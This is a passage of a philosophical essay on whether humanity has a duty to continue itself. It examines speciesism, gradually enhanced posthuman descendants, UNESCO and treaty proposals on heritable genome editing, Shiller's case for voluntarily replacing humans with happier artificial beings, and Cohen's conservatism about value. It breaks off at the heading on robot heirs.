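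Caviola, in *The Psychology of Speciesism*, reports that people who score high on a scale of speciesist attitudes tend to score high on racism, sexism and homophobia. He calls the research "purely descriptive" but suggests that the link might make us question speciesism. It might, but a correlation cannot show whether two attitudes are wrong for the same reason. If loyalty to family went with hostility to strangers, we wouldn't conclude that parents should stop favouring their children.

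A more ambitious argument tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. Jaquet's *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* says that most meat-eaters think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, yet do it all the time, and reduce their discomfort by deciding that animals matter much less than humans. If that is why they believe it, the belief is unjustified, because the process that produced it has nothing to do with whether it is true. This seriously challenges how people rank pigs, but it does not explain why more than half of the participants preferred humans to Atlans, which people do not eat.

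Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found evidence that people go by how likeable an animal is when they think emotionally, and rank humans higher when they deliberate. The preference for humans is therefore not simply a gut feeling that reflection would remove. The children's answers suggest that adults have partly learned the preference, but that does not by itself make it a prejudice, since people also learn honesty.

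### Whether a shared history is a better basis

If Singer is right, a duty to continue *Homo sapiens* as such is hard to defend. Suppose we could leave the Earth to either of two populations with equal minds and equally good lives, only one of them human. On the species reading, the duty would require us to choose the human population, even though the two differed only in biology. This would be the same choice as in the fire, but between populations instead of individuals.

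A defender could answer that wanting a species to last is different from ranking its members' interests above others'. Conservationists want to save the white rhinoceros without thinking that a rhinoceros's pain matters more than a horse's, which is consistent with Singer's principle. But a duty of this kind would be no stronger than our duty to the rhinoceros, and most people who believe in a duty of continuation think that our extinction would be much worse than the rhinoceros's. If they explain the difference by our capacity for reason or art, they have to accept non-human successors with the same capacity.

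The lineage reading seems to do better because it relies on a relationship and doesn't require anyone to be superior. Caviola and colleagues compare the view that every species may favour its own to the view of an American who says "America first" and accepts that a French person may say "France first". Similarly, we could have a duty to continue our history, and the Atlans a duty to continue theirs.

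Jaquet's principle makes this harder. If shared history justifies the preference, then who is included must depend on shared history. A machine brought up in a human household, speaking its language and grieving for its dead, would share more of that household's history than a human child brought up by Atlans. A defender who accepted the child and refused the machine would seem to be using history as an excuse for favouring his own species. He could reply that history includes ancestry, but then the preference rests on ancestry, and racists have also described their aim as preserving a heritage. Unlike their heritage, a history of all humanity would at least exclude no human being, but it would still exclude the machine for its birth alone.

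The lineage reading therefore survives the charge of speciesism if outsiders can join the history by taking part in it, but then the duty no longer guarantees that our successors will be human.

McMahan's points about partiality further limit a duty to continue humanity that is based on our ties to other humans. Our ties to our grandchildren are close, but our tie to people born ten thousand years from now is probably no stronger than our tie to an unknown fellow citizen. The duty would therefore be strong for the next few generations and weak for the distant future, unless each generation took it up afresh. It would also require us to help our own without permitting us to harm others. We could raise children, teach them what we know and decline to build any successors. But if conscious machines already existed and wanted to go on living, we could not destroy them to keep the world for our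 descendants.

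## Enhanced descendants who are no longer Homo sapiens

Our own descendants could also turn out not to be human. Suppose parents edit their daughter's genes slightly, perhaps to spare her a disease or improve her memory. She does the same for her children, and the practice continues until some of her descendants could not have had children with anyone from the first generation. By the usual biological test, *Homo sapiens* has disappeared, even though nobody in this line died early or went childless and every child grew up with parents much like herself.

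*Bioethics and Transhumanism* (Porter 2017) describes a posthuman as "no longer unambiguously human". In a line of descent from humans to posthumans, many people in the middle would be neither clearly human nor clearly anything else. If the duty is to continue the species, someone along the line must break it, but it is hard to say who.

### Looking for the step

Suppose, for simplicity, that two people can have children together only if their genomes differ by fewer than 1,000 edits, and that each generation adds 10. Generation 100 could not interbreed with generation 0, although generation 99 still could. Where this break falls depends on which generation we count from. If we start from generation 1, it falls at generation 101. Generation 100 could have had children with anyone from the 99 generations before it, and the parents in generation 99 made the same kind of change that their own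 parents had made.

Barriers to reproduction do not depend on a simple count of edits, but the same pattern occurs in nature. *Ensatina* salamanders live in a ring of populations around California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed, but the populations at the two ends of the ring rarely do where they meet.

Our own ancestry is a line of this kind. Anthropologists assign some fossils about 300,000 years old to *Homo sapiens* and many older ones to species such as *Homo erectus*, but no mother along the way belonged to a different species from her baby. If *Homo erectus* had been under a duty to continue its own species, it would have failed by evolving into us, which hardly anyone regrets. Finneron-Burns mentions in a note that *Homo sapiens* might itself evolve into another species of *Homo*, and she presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not call this the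 extinction of humanity or consider it particularly bad.

The comparison with our own evolution from earlier species is limited because nobody chose that change, and we benefited from it, so we are not impartial judges. It shows that a change of species need not be a betrayal, but it leaves open whether some changes in our descendants would mean that we had failed.

A defender of the species reading might say that each generation has a duty to continue its own species, defined as everyone with whom it could interbreed. No generation in the line would then break the duty, because each could interbreed with the one before it. But the duty would also permit any change, however terrible, that happened slowly enough.

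The defender could instead fix the standard to people as they are today. The boundary would be vague but could still be useful, just as some men are certainly bald even though no exact number of hairs makes a man bald. Generation 1,000 would certainly not be *Homo sapiens*, so the line as a whole would have broken the duty even though no single couple had. Parfit's example of a thousand torturers gives a reason to take this seriously. Each torturer increases a victim's pain by too little for the victim to notice, but together they inflict agony. It would be absurd to excuse them all because no single one made a perceptible difference.

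But Parfit's victim suffers, whereas the last generation in our line may be healthy and happy. Their inability to have children with people who died thousands of years ago harms nobody. If the change is bad, it must be because our descendants lose something else along the way.

### Reasons to welcome the change

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, thinks that such a change need not be a catastrophe, and that permanently ruling it out might be one. Humanity could survive but never reach "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. Bostrom calls this permanent stagnation and ranks it with extinction in seriousness. A mature civilisation could, among other things, redesign human biology.

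He ranks it so high because of the number of lives a mature civilisation could support. He estimates that at least 10^16 people could still live on Earth if a billion at a time lived there for a billion years. If future minds ran mainly on computers, the accessible universe could hold the equivalent of at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. These figures would impress someone who accepts the Argument from Additional Lives, but those who share the intuition of neutrality could regard a long, unenhanced human history as perfectly good.

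Bostrom says that whether a change would be welcome depends on what we changed into, but his definition of humanity excludes very little. He takes "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, so descendants who were brilliant engineers but felt no affection for anyone would still count as humanity, though he could call that outcome flawed.

Savulescu's chapter "What Do We Owe the Gods?" (2009) is about how we and people enhanced far beyond us, the "gods," should treat one another. According to Grau, Savulescu argues that we have duties to them, as we would to any persons, because the ability to interbreed with us is morally arbitrary. If he is right, generation 100 in our example would have the same claims on us as anyone else, and the edits would not stop us from meeting a duty to continue persons.

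It is less clear what posthumans would owe us. Savulescu imagines a posthuman who tries to kill a human for the sake of a better world, and compares this with someone who tries to kill a deaf person for the same reason. He concludes that the victim may resist, partly because of the appeal to self-interest that Grau criticises. He thinks a country can be morally entitled to ask its citizens to die for it, even though a citizen might still have most reason to desert. This supports the human's right to fight back, but leaves open whether the posthuman might be morally right to attack.

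Porter, introducing a journal issue on transhumanism, explains that transhumanists worry about this because, if personhood depended on species, humans might deny that posthumans were persons, and posthumans might deny that we were. In the same issue, Joseph Vukov proposes a test much like Kagan's appeal to the typical adults of a species, but applies it to natural kinds in general, so clever robots could pass it too. Porter doubts that this would reassure us. Bostrom has suggested that a superintelligent machine might be as far above a human as a human is above a beetle, and minds far above us might not consider any of our capacities advanced.

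In the line of descent we started with, the people on either side of this gap would never meet, and the last generation would know the first only from records. The danger arises if some families edit their children's genes and others do not, because both kinds of people would then have to live alongside each other.

### What Agar and Jonas think we would lose

In *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own*, the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar suggests that radically improving people's thinking and feeling might raise their moral standing, giving them stronger claims to benefits and to protection from harm. Everyone else would then have lower standing by comparison, and could lose out, or even be sacrificed, when interests conflicted. Agar thinks that large benefits to the enhanced would not make up for this. He also argues that we are not obliged to create beings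 whose needs would take precedence over ours, since those needs will not arise if we do not create the beings. This resembles Frick's comparison with promises, which we must keep but need not make.

It is doubtful that enhancement can raise moral standing. On one common view, standing depends on passing a threshold, such as being able to act for reasons, and everyone above the threshold counts equally. A genius has no greater right to life than anyone else. Even if Agar is right about standing, his argument depends on enhanced people harming those who remain unenhanced, and no one would remain unenhanced if all families changed together. His argument therefore counts against dividing humanity, but it does not show that a duty to continue humanity rules out transforming all of it.

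Agar has another argument that applies even if everybody changes. He accepts moderate enhancement, which improves people's abilities roughly within the present human range, and opposes radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. We can imagine being a sprinter who is somewhat faster than anyone before him, and this is part of why his race matters to us. If machinery in his legs let him run like a cheetah, he would run faster, but we could no longer relate to his running as a human achievement. Agar thinks the same holds for much of what we value in our mental lives. Beyond a certain point, an enhancement can make someone more effective at an activity while destroying what made it worthwhile for beings like us.

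This argument gives people now alive a good reason not to want radical enhancement for themselves or their children. It works less well against the slow line. Each generation enhances its children only moderately by its own standards, so every step looks acceptable unless Agar fixes the standard to today's human abilities. And if what is valuable to a being depends on what kind of being it is, people in generation 100 can reply that their own races and friendships are valuable to them. We are the ones who lose something, because we want what we love to continue.

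A related argument is that we should keep human nature simply because it is ours. Its strongest form was developed in part by Savulescu, a persistent critic of Williams. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) start from G. A. Cohen's defence of keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. In their example, we could build a finer Great Pyramid on the site of the old one. We would have reason to refuse, and if we went ahead, we should regret what we had destroyed. They also describe a family that keeps a rickety dining table because of the conversations held around it. Cohen said that he would not want genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, such as envy, because they are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish.

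Pugh and colleagues conclude that such partiality could at most set limits on enhancement. Cohen admits that a big enough improvement can justify replacement, and many enhancements, such as longer life, help to preserve what we already value. Pugh and colleagues add that people who improve human nature are not replacing it wholesale. That is true of any single edit, but enough improvements can add up to a replacement, as they do in our line of descendants, just as a family might replace its table one leg and one plank at a time. The kind of limit they allow would matter most here, though they would still have to say where it fell.

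In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas's first imperative is that there be a mankind, and he tells us to act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He thought we are responsible for the idea of humanity, not just for the particular people who will exist. He therefore cared more that future people be capable of responsibility than that they be happy. Engineering our descendants to be content but incapable of responsibility would violate his imperative, even if none of them ever complained.

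Hans Jonas feared genetic engineering because he doubted that anyone was fit to decide what human beings should become, and he thought that when everything is at stake we should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. His argument does not need the religious belief that God fixed human nature. But if the ability to take responsibility is what matters, descendants who were more responsible than we are would satisfy his imperative very well, whatever their genes. His argument would then be a warning about risk, because we would be altering the faculties we use to judge whether an alteration is good, and a generation that had lost some of its conscience might not notice.

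### UNESCO's Article 3

In November 1997, UNESCO's member states adopted a Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations. Article 3 is the closest any international document comes to a duty to continue humanity. Under it, present generations should strive to ensure "the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind" with due respect for human dignity, and the nature and form of human life therefore "must not be undermined in any way whatsoever".

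The two sentences set different requirements. Under the first, people should *strive* to keep humankind going, and the condition about dignity would presumably stop a government from forcing anyone to have children. The second uses the stronger verb "must", and the drafters present it as a consequence of the first. It follows only if perpetuating humankind means perpetuating it in something like its present form, which Bostrom denies.

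Much depends on what "undermined" means. Parents who remove a gene for a fatal disease change the human genome, but it would be strange to accuse them of undermining human life. Article 6 of the declaration is closer to the species reading, since it rules out scientific progress that compromises the preservation of the human species. Yet UNESCO's declaration on the human genome, which the same conference adopted, states that the genome "by its nature evolves". Together, the two texts forbid us to damage humanity without requiring that it stay the same, and they do not specify which changes count as damage.

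The declaration is not a treaty, and no court can enforce it. Its later influence has mostly been on other subjects. The preamble of UNESCO's *Declaration of Ethical Principles in Relation to Climate Change* (2017) refers to it, and the United Nations system's 2023 principles on future generations cite it as a precedent. A policy brief, *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (2023), argued for a new declaration, citing war, pandemics, extreme weather and poverty. Its proposals included a forum for future generations and a permanent voice for them within the UN.

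World leaders adopted the UN Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. It is a political commitment and creates no legal obligations. In it, the leaders promised to protect the interests of future people in matters such as peace, poverty, the climate and new technology, but they did not repeat the sentence in UNESCO's 1997 declaration about the nature and form of human life.

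### A treaty to preserve the species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the American health lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed something much stricter, a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Their draft came out of a conference at Boston University in September 2001. Article 1 would require states to ban starting a pregnancy with embryos or reproductive cells that had undergone intentional, inheritable genetic modification, and Article 2 would ban starting one by cloning. They also wanted both acts to become international crimes. Other articles would require national oversight of fertility clinics and set up a conference of the parties, and no state could opt out of particular provisions.

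In "Protecting the Endangered Human" (2002), George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi argue that human rights rest on our common humanity, so altering the species threatens the foundation of those rights. They also predict violence. If some parents produced "better" children, a new species or subspecies might emerge and regard ordinary people as savages, fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary people might also attack first. Annas and his colleagues therefore call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction, and hold that only a body representing everyone on the planet could rightly decide to alter the species.

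The prediction depends on two groups living side by side. Annas and colleagues reply, in effect, that they would, dismissing equal access to genetic improvement as "pie in the sky" when most of the world lacks modern medical care. This is a serious practical objection to defenses of enhancement that assume all families would change together, but it does not show what would be wrong if they did. It is also not obvious that rights depend on belonging to our species, since we could extend them to anyone who can suffer or reason.

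The treaty does deal neatly with the boundary problem. No later step in the line is a natural place to stop, so the treaty would ban the first. This rule is easy to apply, but it would also ban editing out spinal muscular atrophy, a disease caused by a defect in one gene, even though removing it would not move anyone towards a new species. Nor would the treaty preserve *Homo sapiens* forever. Every baby is born with some new mutations, and over a long enough time, unedited descendants might also become a new species. The treaty would prohibit making a new species on purpose. It also does not oblige anyone to keep the species going, so humanity could comply with it and still die out.

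Annas and colleagues acknowledge, outside the text of the treaty, that cloning might save humanity if a catastrophe made everyone sterile, but they foresee no such need. In James's childless world, though, the strict wording of Article 2 would forbid the only means of producing more humans.

The proposed convention has no legal force because no group of states adopted it. France and Germany proposed a narrower treaty, against cloning alone, at the United Nations, but that effort also failed. In November 2003 a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks (Center for Genetics and Society, *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*, 2003). The outcome in 2005 was a declaration on human cloning, which is not binding law (Finegan 2016).

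Binding rules exist only at the regional and national level. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 permits changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of descendants. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* quotes the convention's explanatory notes, which warn that misuse of genetics might endanger "the species itself". According to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the 29 states that have ratified the convention are among more than 50 nations whose laws require restraint.

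The consensus behind these rules has weakened. By the end of the 1990s most governments and bioethicists thought nobody should make inheritable changes, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Right to Design Babies?*, but the debate reopened in 2015 after researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and scientists around the world condemned him. The girls are plainly human, but their birth was a first step of the kind that Annas and colleagues wanted to outlaw.

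### Whether unbroken parenthood is enough

A simpler answer to the boundary problem is that nothing has gone wrong as long as parents keep having and raising children. This would explain why we don't think *Homo erectus* failed, at least in the populations that led to us. It also resembles Scheffler's wish to extend the chain of generations.

But a line of parents and children can end in descendants of any kind. Suppose each generation is slightly more placid and less curious than the one before, until the last can no longer speak and spends its days eating contentedly. The result is the same as that of the Stupid Virus, and taking thousands of years to reach it does not make it better. Parenthood would be enough only if the descendants also kept whatever makes humanity worth continuing.

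It is also unclear what counts as parenthood. Annas told a Senate committee that a human clone would be the first person with a single genetic parent. The geneticist Richard Lewontin answered that the clone's parents would be the donor's own mother and father, which makes the donor an older sibling. If a sterile generation survived by cloning itself, Lewontin's view implies that the family tree would gain no new level. Yet it would be very odd to say that humanity had failed to continue when a new generation of children had grown up and learned to talk. As adoption also suggests, the link that matters seems to be upbringing, which genes usually accompany.

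If so, an AI raised as a child could belong to the chain, as an artificial child might in James's infertile world, but an AI built as an adult could not. Like any other descendant, the AI raised as a child would also have to keep what makes humanity worth continuing, which most people think includes having experiences.

Uploads fit the idea less well, because an upload is not anyone's child. If uploading preserves the person, a woman who uploads herself has lived longer. A population of uploads who lived indefinitely and never made anyone new might continue humanity, in which case parenthood would not be necessary either. If uploading only makes a copy, the woman has died and left behind something with her memories, which might bring up her children in her place.

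In a final case, engineers raise the artificial share of people's brains by one percentage point each generation. After a hundred generations the children's brains are entirely artificial, yet every child in the line had loving parents whose brains were almost the same as their own. Anyone who accepts the genetically edited line because the change was gradual and the parenthood unbroken must accept this one too, or find some other difference. That difference might be consciousness. If experience requires living tissue, it would disappear somewhere along the line, perhaps without anyone noticing, because the children would have learned to talk about their feelings just as their parents did.

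If the artificial children were not conscious, that would be a disaster, and the unbroken line of parents and children would do nothing to lessen it. If they were conscious, it would be hard to explain why a generation of the same children, built all at once and brought up just as well, could not be our heirs. Gradual change does have a practical advantage, which answers some of Jonas's fears. Each generation could see how earlier changes had turned out and refuse to make more, provided it still had the judgement to do so.

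## Replacing humanity with happier machines

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that once we can design artificial beings who live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction so that our resources can go to them. Unlike gradual change over generations, this would require a decision to end humanity.

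In Shiller's proposal, people could raise artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. If each generation were half the size of the last, a population of eight billion would take about 33 generations to disappear. Shiller rules out mass suicide and does not defend forcing the change on people who don't want it. He would not stop anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether continuing humanity would be wrong. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do.

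### From not harming the future to improving it

Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and artistic insight. He also assumes that we could build them without our faults. Evolution shaped us to survive, not to be happy, so we age, fall ill, want things we cannot have and treat one another cruelly.

His moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make a fairly small sacrifice when it would make later generations much better off, even if this changes who will exist. His defence starts from a principle few people reject, that we should not make ourselves better off if this lowers the well-being of future generations by far more. Suppose we go on polluting because it makes us richer. This also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people who later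 suffer from the pollution would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are still worth living, we have not made them worse off, yet most of us think we have acted wrongly.

Shiller asks how it could be wrong to leave behind a worse future, for example by polluting, but acceptable to pass up a better one. Both are choices between two possible populations, one of them better off, and neither changes the welfare of any particular person. So we cannot distinguish them by saying that polluting lowers people's welfare while passing up a better future only fails to raise it. Shiller adds that if harms to the future counted and benefits did not, we could justify hardly any important policy, because nearly all do some harm in the long run.

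A critic might say that we should judge harm and benefit relative to the path history is already on. Shiller replies that there may be no such path when the future depends so heavily on what we choose. His reply is less convincing for replacement than for most policies, since people having human children is about as clear a default as there is. But a default would show at most that passing up a better future is less bad than causing a worse one, and we could still have reason to choose the better future.

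The rest of the argument is that land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial beings could get more well-being out of them than we do. Shiller compares this with Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. He thinks it makes no moral difference that an artificial child would be made of silicon. The case for replacement is also stronger than the case for choosing one healthy child, because every later generation would benefit.

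The principle applies only if the harm to us is comparatively small. If Scheffler is right about how people would feel in a world without births, and artificial heirs would not console them, the last humans might suffer greatly. Shiller sees no reason why they must despair, since they would have each other and their artificial children for company. Even if he is wrong, the misery would last a few generations and the benefits might last millions of years, so someone who only compares amounts of welfare could still consider the harm comparatively small.

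### Three objections and Shiller's answers

One objection to replacing humanity with happier machines is that our imperfections may make our lives better. If we could have whatever we wanted, we might be happy but achieve nothing worthwhile. Shiller accepts that obstacles can improve a life, but thinks it very unlikely that we happen to have the ideal amount of misery. He points out that we do not teach our children to mismanage money so that they will value financial security more when they achieve it. He adds that designers could give artificial beings whatever limits were good for them, including mortality, a gambling problem or repeated failure in love. He does not discuss how disturbing this would be, though a parent who gave a child a gambling problem to add depth to its life would be a monster.

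We could also improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller answers that evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair, and that it will probably be easier to start again. He adds that even perfected humans would need food and a great deal of space. But if improved humans could live as well as machines, the only remaining advantage of machines would be that the Earth could support more of them. That is a reason for replacement only if adding happy lives makes the world better, which someone who is neutral about adding people would deny.

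The objection from diversity is that we should preserve humanity as we preserve gorillas and blue whales, even if other creatures would live better. Shiller agrees that filling the planet with identical happy machines would lose something, but he thinks artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do and could leave more of the Earth to nature. He doubts it is fair to create people with worse lives to make the world more varied. If we want to keep our species for diversity, he thinks a "token number" of humans in small communities would be enough.

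Shiller allows that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one. They could also say that we owe future generations little, which he considers an extreme view, or that something about us is irreplaceable. The only candidate he can think of is that we are a product of undirected nature, and he considers it ad hoc to treat that as a chief virtue.

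### When beneficence recommends our extinction

The philosopher Richard Kraut also bases a duty to continue humanity on beneficence. He thinks we should go on having human descendants for as long as the universe allows, because human lives contain such great goods and we ought to benefit others. Murphy (2016), in *What Justifies a Future with Humans in It?*, objects that beneficence might instead favor extinction if we could give our descendants greater goods by moving them away from current human nature. He finds it ironic that Kraut's argument "opens the door to the possible extinction of human life" (quoted in Lavazza and Vilaça 2024, *Human Extinction and AI*). Shiller's proposal, published a year after Murphy's paper, goes further by replacing humans with machines rather than altered humans.

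Kraut could reply that human goods are special. Murphy grants that they may be distinctive but denies that this gives us a reason to perpetuate them. What is good for humans is not necessarily good for bacteria, and he sees no need to suppose that one "master good" underlies everything that is good for anything.

But this also creates a problem for Shiller. If different kinds of being have different goods that share no common measure, we may be unable to say that machines would live better than we do. Shiller can avoid the problem by describing machines that want much the same things as we do and get more of them, since the comparison makes more sense the more they resemble us.

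Kraut could also say that we owe beneficence to human beings in particular, much as parents owe more to their own children than to happier children elsewhere. But this kind of partiality, like loyalty to the people in Williams's burning building, gives us no reason to create anyone. Murphy concludes that beneficence supports a human future only until a stronger reason overrides it. He still thinks we should try to prevent man-made catastrophes, because these would end the good lives of people already alive.

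### Ten billion humans or ten billion machines

Suppose the same resources could support either ten billion humans at a welfare level of 60 each or ten billion conscious machines at 90 each. A life at zero is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Each human generation would have a total welfare of 600 billion, and each machine generation would have 900 billion.

The total view, as Torres defines it, ranks outcomes only by the total value they contain. On this view the machines are better by 300 billion points of welfare in every generation. If the last ten billion humans each lost 10 points from sadness at being the last, the one-time loss would be 100 billion, and the first generation of machines would make up for it three times over. Machines with a welfare of 61 each would also be better than us, as would twenty billion machines with only 31 each.

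Torres reports that the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes" because of the happiness that would be lost. If happier machines could replace us, the same concern would count in favour of that refusal. Torres notes that some views that seem to oppose extinction favour it if "humanity" means only our own species.

Someone who is neutral about adding happy people can't stay out of this dispute on that ground. Their neutrality concerns whether to add people, but here ten billion individuals will exist whichever plan we follow, and we have to choose which ten billion. A woman who learns that any child she conceives this month will have a painful disease has a reason to wait, even though she would then have a different child. We can accept this without thinking that she has any reason to have a child at all.

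Frick holds in a note that if two populations are equally large, the one whose members are happier is better, whoever they are. He does not apply this principle to machines, but it seems to me to favour the ten billion machines unless humanity's final value weighs against them.

Neutrality also permits a third choice, creating nobody. But Frick's argument for the duty gives us a reason not to choose it. If humanity's final value lies in qualities that machines could share, such as reason or a sense of justice, we have a reason to make sure that successors exist, and machines would be the better successors. A duty to continue persons or rational agents would then support Shiller's conclusion. Humanity's final value clearly counts against replacement only if the duty is to continue our species or our particular history.

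Frick's principle applies only when the populations are the same size, so this result may not hold when the sizes differ. Ten billion and one machines might not rank precisely against ten billion humans, because neutral additions are hard to compare. But it would be strange if one extra machine were enough to save humanity from replacement. Anyone who wants to resist Shiller's argument needs a reason to keep humanity even when something better could take its place.

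### What cherishing protects

Cohen's bias in favour of keeping valuable things, which Pugh and colleagues applied to human nature, might give such a reason. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), Cohen points out that we can value a thing "until something better comes along", but cannot cherish it in that way. A man can cherish his old dog and one day love another dog more, but not if he would trade the old one in as soon as a better one became available.

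Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make one that is only somewhat better. Cohen thinks this person treats the first statue as a mere vessel of aesthetic value. Similarly, if we would give up humanity because machines could be happier, we seem to treat human beings as mere vessels of happiness.

The analogy is imperfect because Shiller would not destroy anybody. Existing people would live out their lives, and he would only prevent future humans from existing. Cohen does extend his bias to things that will exist in the future, but Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, explains that it covers only things whose existence does not depend on the choice we are making. Our choice would determine whether future humans exist, so the bias does not protect them.

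Bader also considers a case in which something will disappear whatever we do, and we can choose only what replaces it. He thinks the bias then merely favours something filling the place, no matter what it is. Everyone alive today will die and someone else will take their place, so conservatism about individual people gives us no reason to prefer human successors to machines.

It could protect the species or its culture, both of which exist now and could outlast everyone alive. One of Cohen's favourite examples was All Souls College in Oxford, which has outlived all its early fellows. If humanity is like a college, we might have a reason to preserve it even though we have no reason to create any particular person. But a college can admit new kinds of members, and so can a culture. Someone who cherished the culture might therefore see its takeover by machines as something like a radical reform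 of the college rather than its destruction, though someone who cherished the species could not see it that way.

Nebel doubts that Cohen has explained why we should regret losing a valuable thing itself, in addition to losing its value. He suggests that we have a reason to preserve a thing when preserving it is good for that thing. Bulldozing an ecosystem seems bad for the ecosystem, and building a better one elsewhere does not make up for that. If humanity as a whole can fare well or badly, its extinction could be bad for it in the same way. But Nebel allows that people may disagree about whether anything besides sentient beings has a good of its own, and those who think nothing else does will not see extinction as bad for anyone in this case.

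Scheffler defends a different version. According to the University of Oxford's summary of his 2015 lecture *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations*, he argues that our disposition to preserve what we value strongly supports concern for our successors. Nebel interprets him as holding that we must be acquainted with a thing to value it, so we cannot yet value machines that nobody has built. This explains why people today would refuse Shiller's trade, but the reason might not last, because after a century of living with artificial neighbours, people might value them as much as they value other humans.

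### How large a gain would be enough

Cohen's bias gives us a reason against replacement but does not forbid it, and Bader states precisely when a gain would be large enough. If *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that *x* has because it already exists, we should replace it only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

In the example, *y* − *x* is 300 billion, or 30 points per individual. We should make way for the machines if humanity's extra weight is 20 points per individual, but not if it is 40. Cohen gives no figure. He compares philosophers to people who care more about which ingredients go into a cake than about the proportions. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that how much one value counts against another is surely a philosophical question. The philosopher Tom Hurka replied in a comment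 that philosophers can make rough comparisons but may be no better than anyone else at exact ones.

Shiller's argument has to proceed without an exact figure for humanity's extra weight, but it gets stronger as more generations are counted. If that weight is a fixed amount, it counts against replacement only once, while the advantage of 300 billion recurs in every generation. Enough generations of happy machines would therefore outweigh any fixed amount. A conservative could say that the weight increases the longer humanity lasts, but would then have to explain why a longer history makes humanity more valuable, and Lenman denies that it does.

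Bader objects to treating the bias as extra value. Suppose that it adds 20 points per individual and that we replace humans at 60 with machines at 75. Beforehand, this looks like a mistake, because we would give up 80 points for 75. Afterwards, the machines exist and have their own 20 extra points, so we seem to have exchanged 80 for 95. The replacement would also make later improvements harder to justify. Machines at 90 would have been good enough to replace us, but they would not be good enough to replace the machines at 75, because the gain of 15 is less than the 20 extra points.

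Bader suggests that we should instead think of existing things as having a status we must respect. If humanity has such a status, the machines' total happiness alone could not justify replacing it. But respecting something's status may require only that we do not destroy it, and a generation that chooses to raise artificial children destroys nothing in the ordinary sense. Cohen thought that the bias he defended sometimes requires us to preserve things as well as not destroy them. So Cohen's view gives us a reason to keep humanity going that a large enough gain would outweigh, while Bader's gives humanity firmer protection but might not require anyone to have children.

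Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists, who add up value, can explain many of Cohen's examples by treating historical significance as a source of final value. An old statue would then be worth more than a new one of equal beauty. Humanity's long history could likewise count in its favour, but machines that we had made and educated would be part of that history too.

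Shiller's suggestion about token communities may let us preserve humanity with little loss of welfare. Suppose we kept ten million humans at 60 and created 9.99 billion machines at 90. The total would be 899.7 billion, so we would get 99.9% of the gain from full replacement. Torres gives estimates of 150 to 40,000 people for the smallest self-sustaining population, so ten million would be plenty. Frick would find it hard to object to so small a number, since he thinks that valuing a form of life does not mean wanting many instances of it.

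I think this compromise is Shiller's most serious challenge to a duty based on humanity's final value, because it could satisfy the duty while giving nearly everything to the machines. Much would depend on how the ten million lived. With their own towns, universities and quarrels, they could be a flourishing humanity, just as Iceland flourishes with fewer than half a million people. If the machines kept them for the sake of diversity, as Shiller suggests, they would be more like the last animals of a species in a well-run zoo.

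## Robot heirs for an uninhabitable Earth

Unlike Shiller, whose machines would replace people who could have carried on, the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça ask what we should do if humans cannot survive because the climate has changed beyond repair or an incurable virus is spreading. They propose building humanoid robots that learn our characteristics by imitating us, so that part of what is valuable about humanity outlasts us. Unless the robots had already been built, the threat would have to develop slowly, because a nuclear war would leave no time to build them.

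In their view, humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because we are sentient, conscious and rational. They rely on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who holds that a thing's importance depends on how much it contributes to the total value of its domain. If nothing of value exists beyond Earth, life on Earth has all the value in the universe. Kahane also assumes that humans are worth far more than other animals, so he concludes that we would then have more cosmic significance than anything else.

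This argument supports something less than absolute value. On Kahane's account, we would matter less if the galaxy turned out to be full of civilisations, although our lives would be no worse. Williams would reject the cosmic scale altogether. The proposal needs only the premises that extinction would destroy something of value and that we should rescue as much of it as we can. The source of that value matters much more than its cosmic scale. Lavazza and Vilaça trace it to sentience, consciousness and rationality together, but then ask only that our heirs "at least be sentient (conscious) or rational", which would admit robots that reason but feel nothing.

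### What the robots would learn

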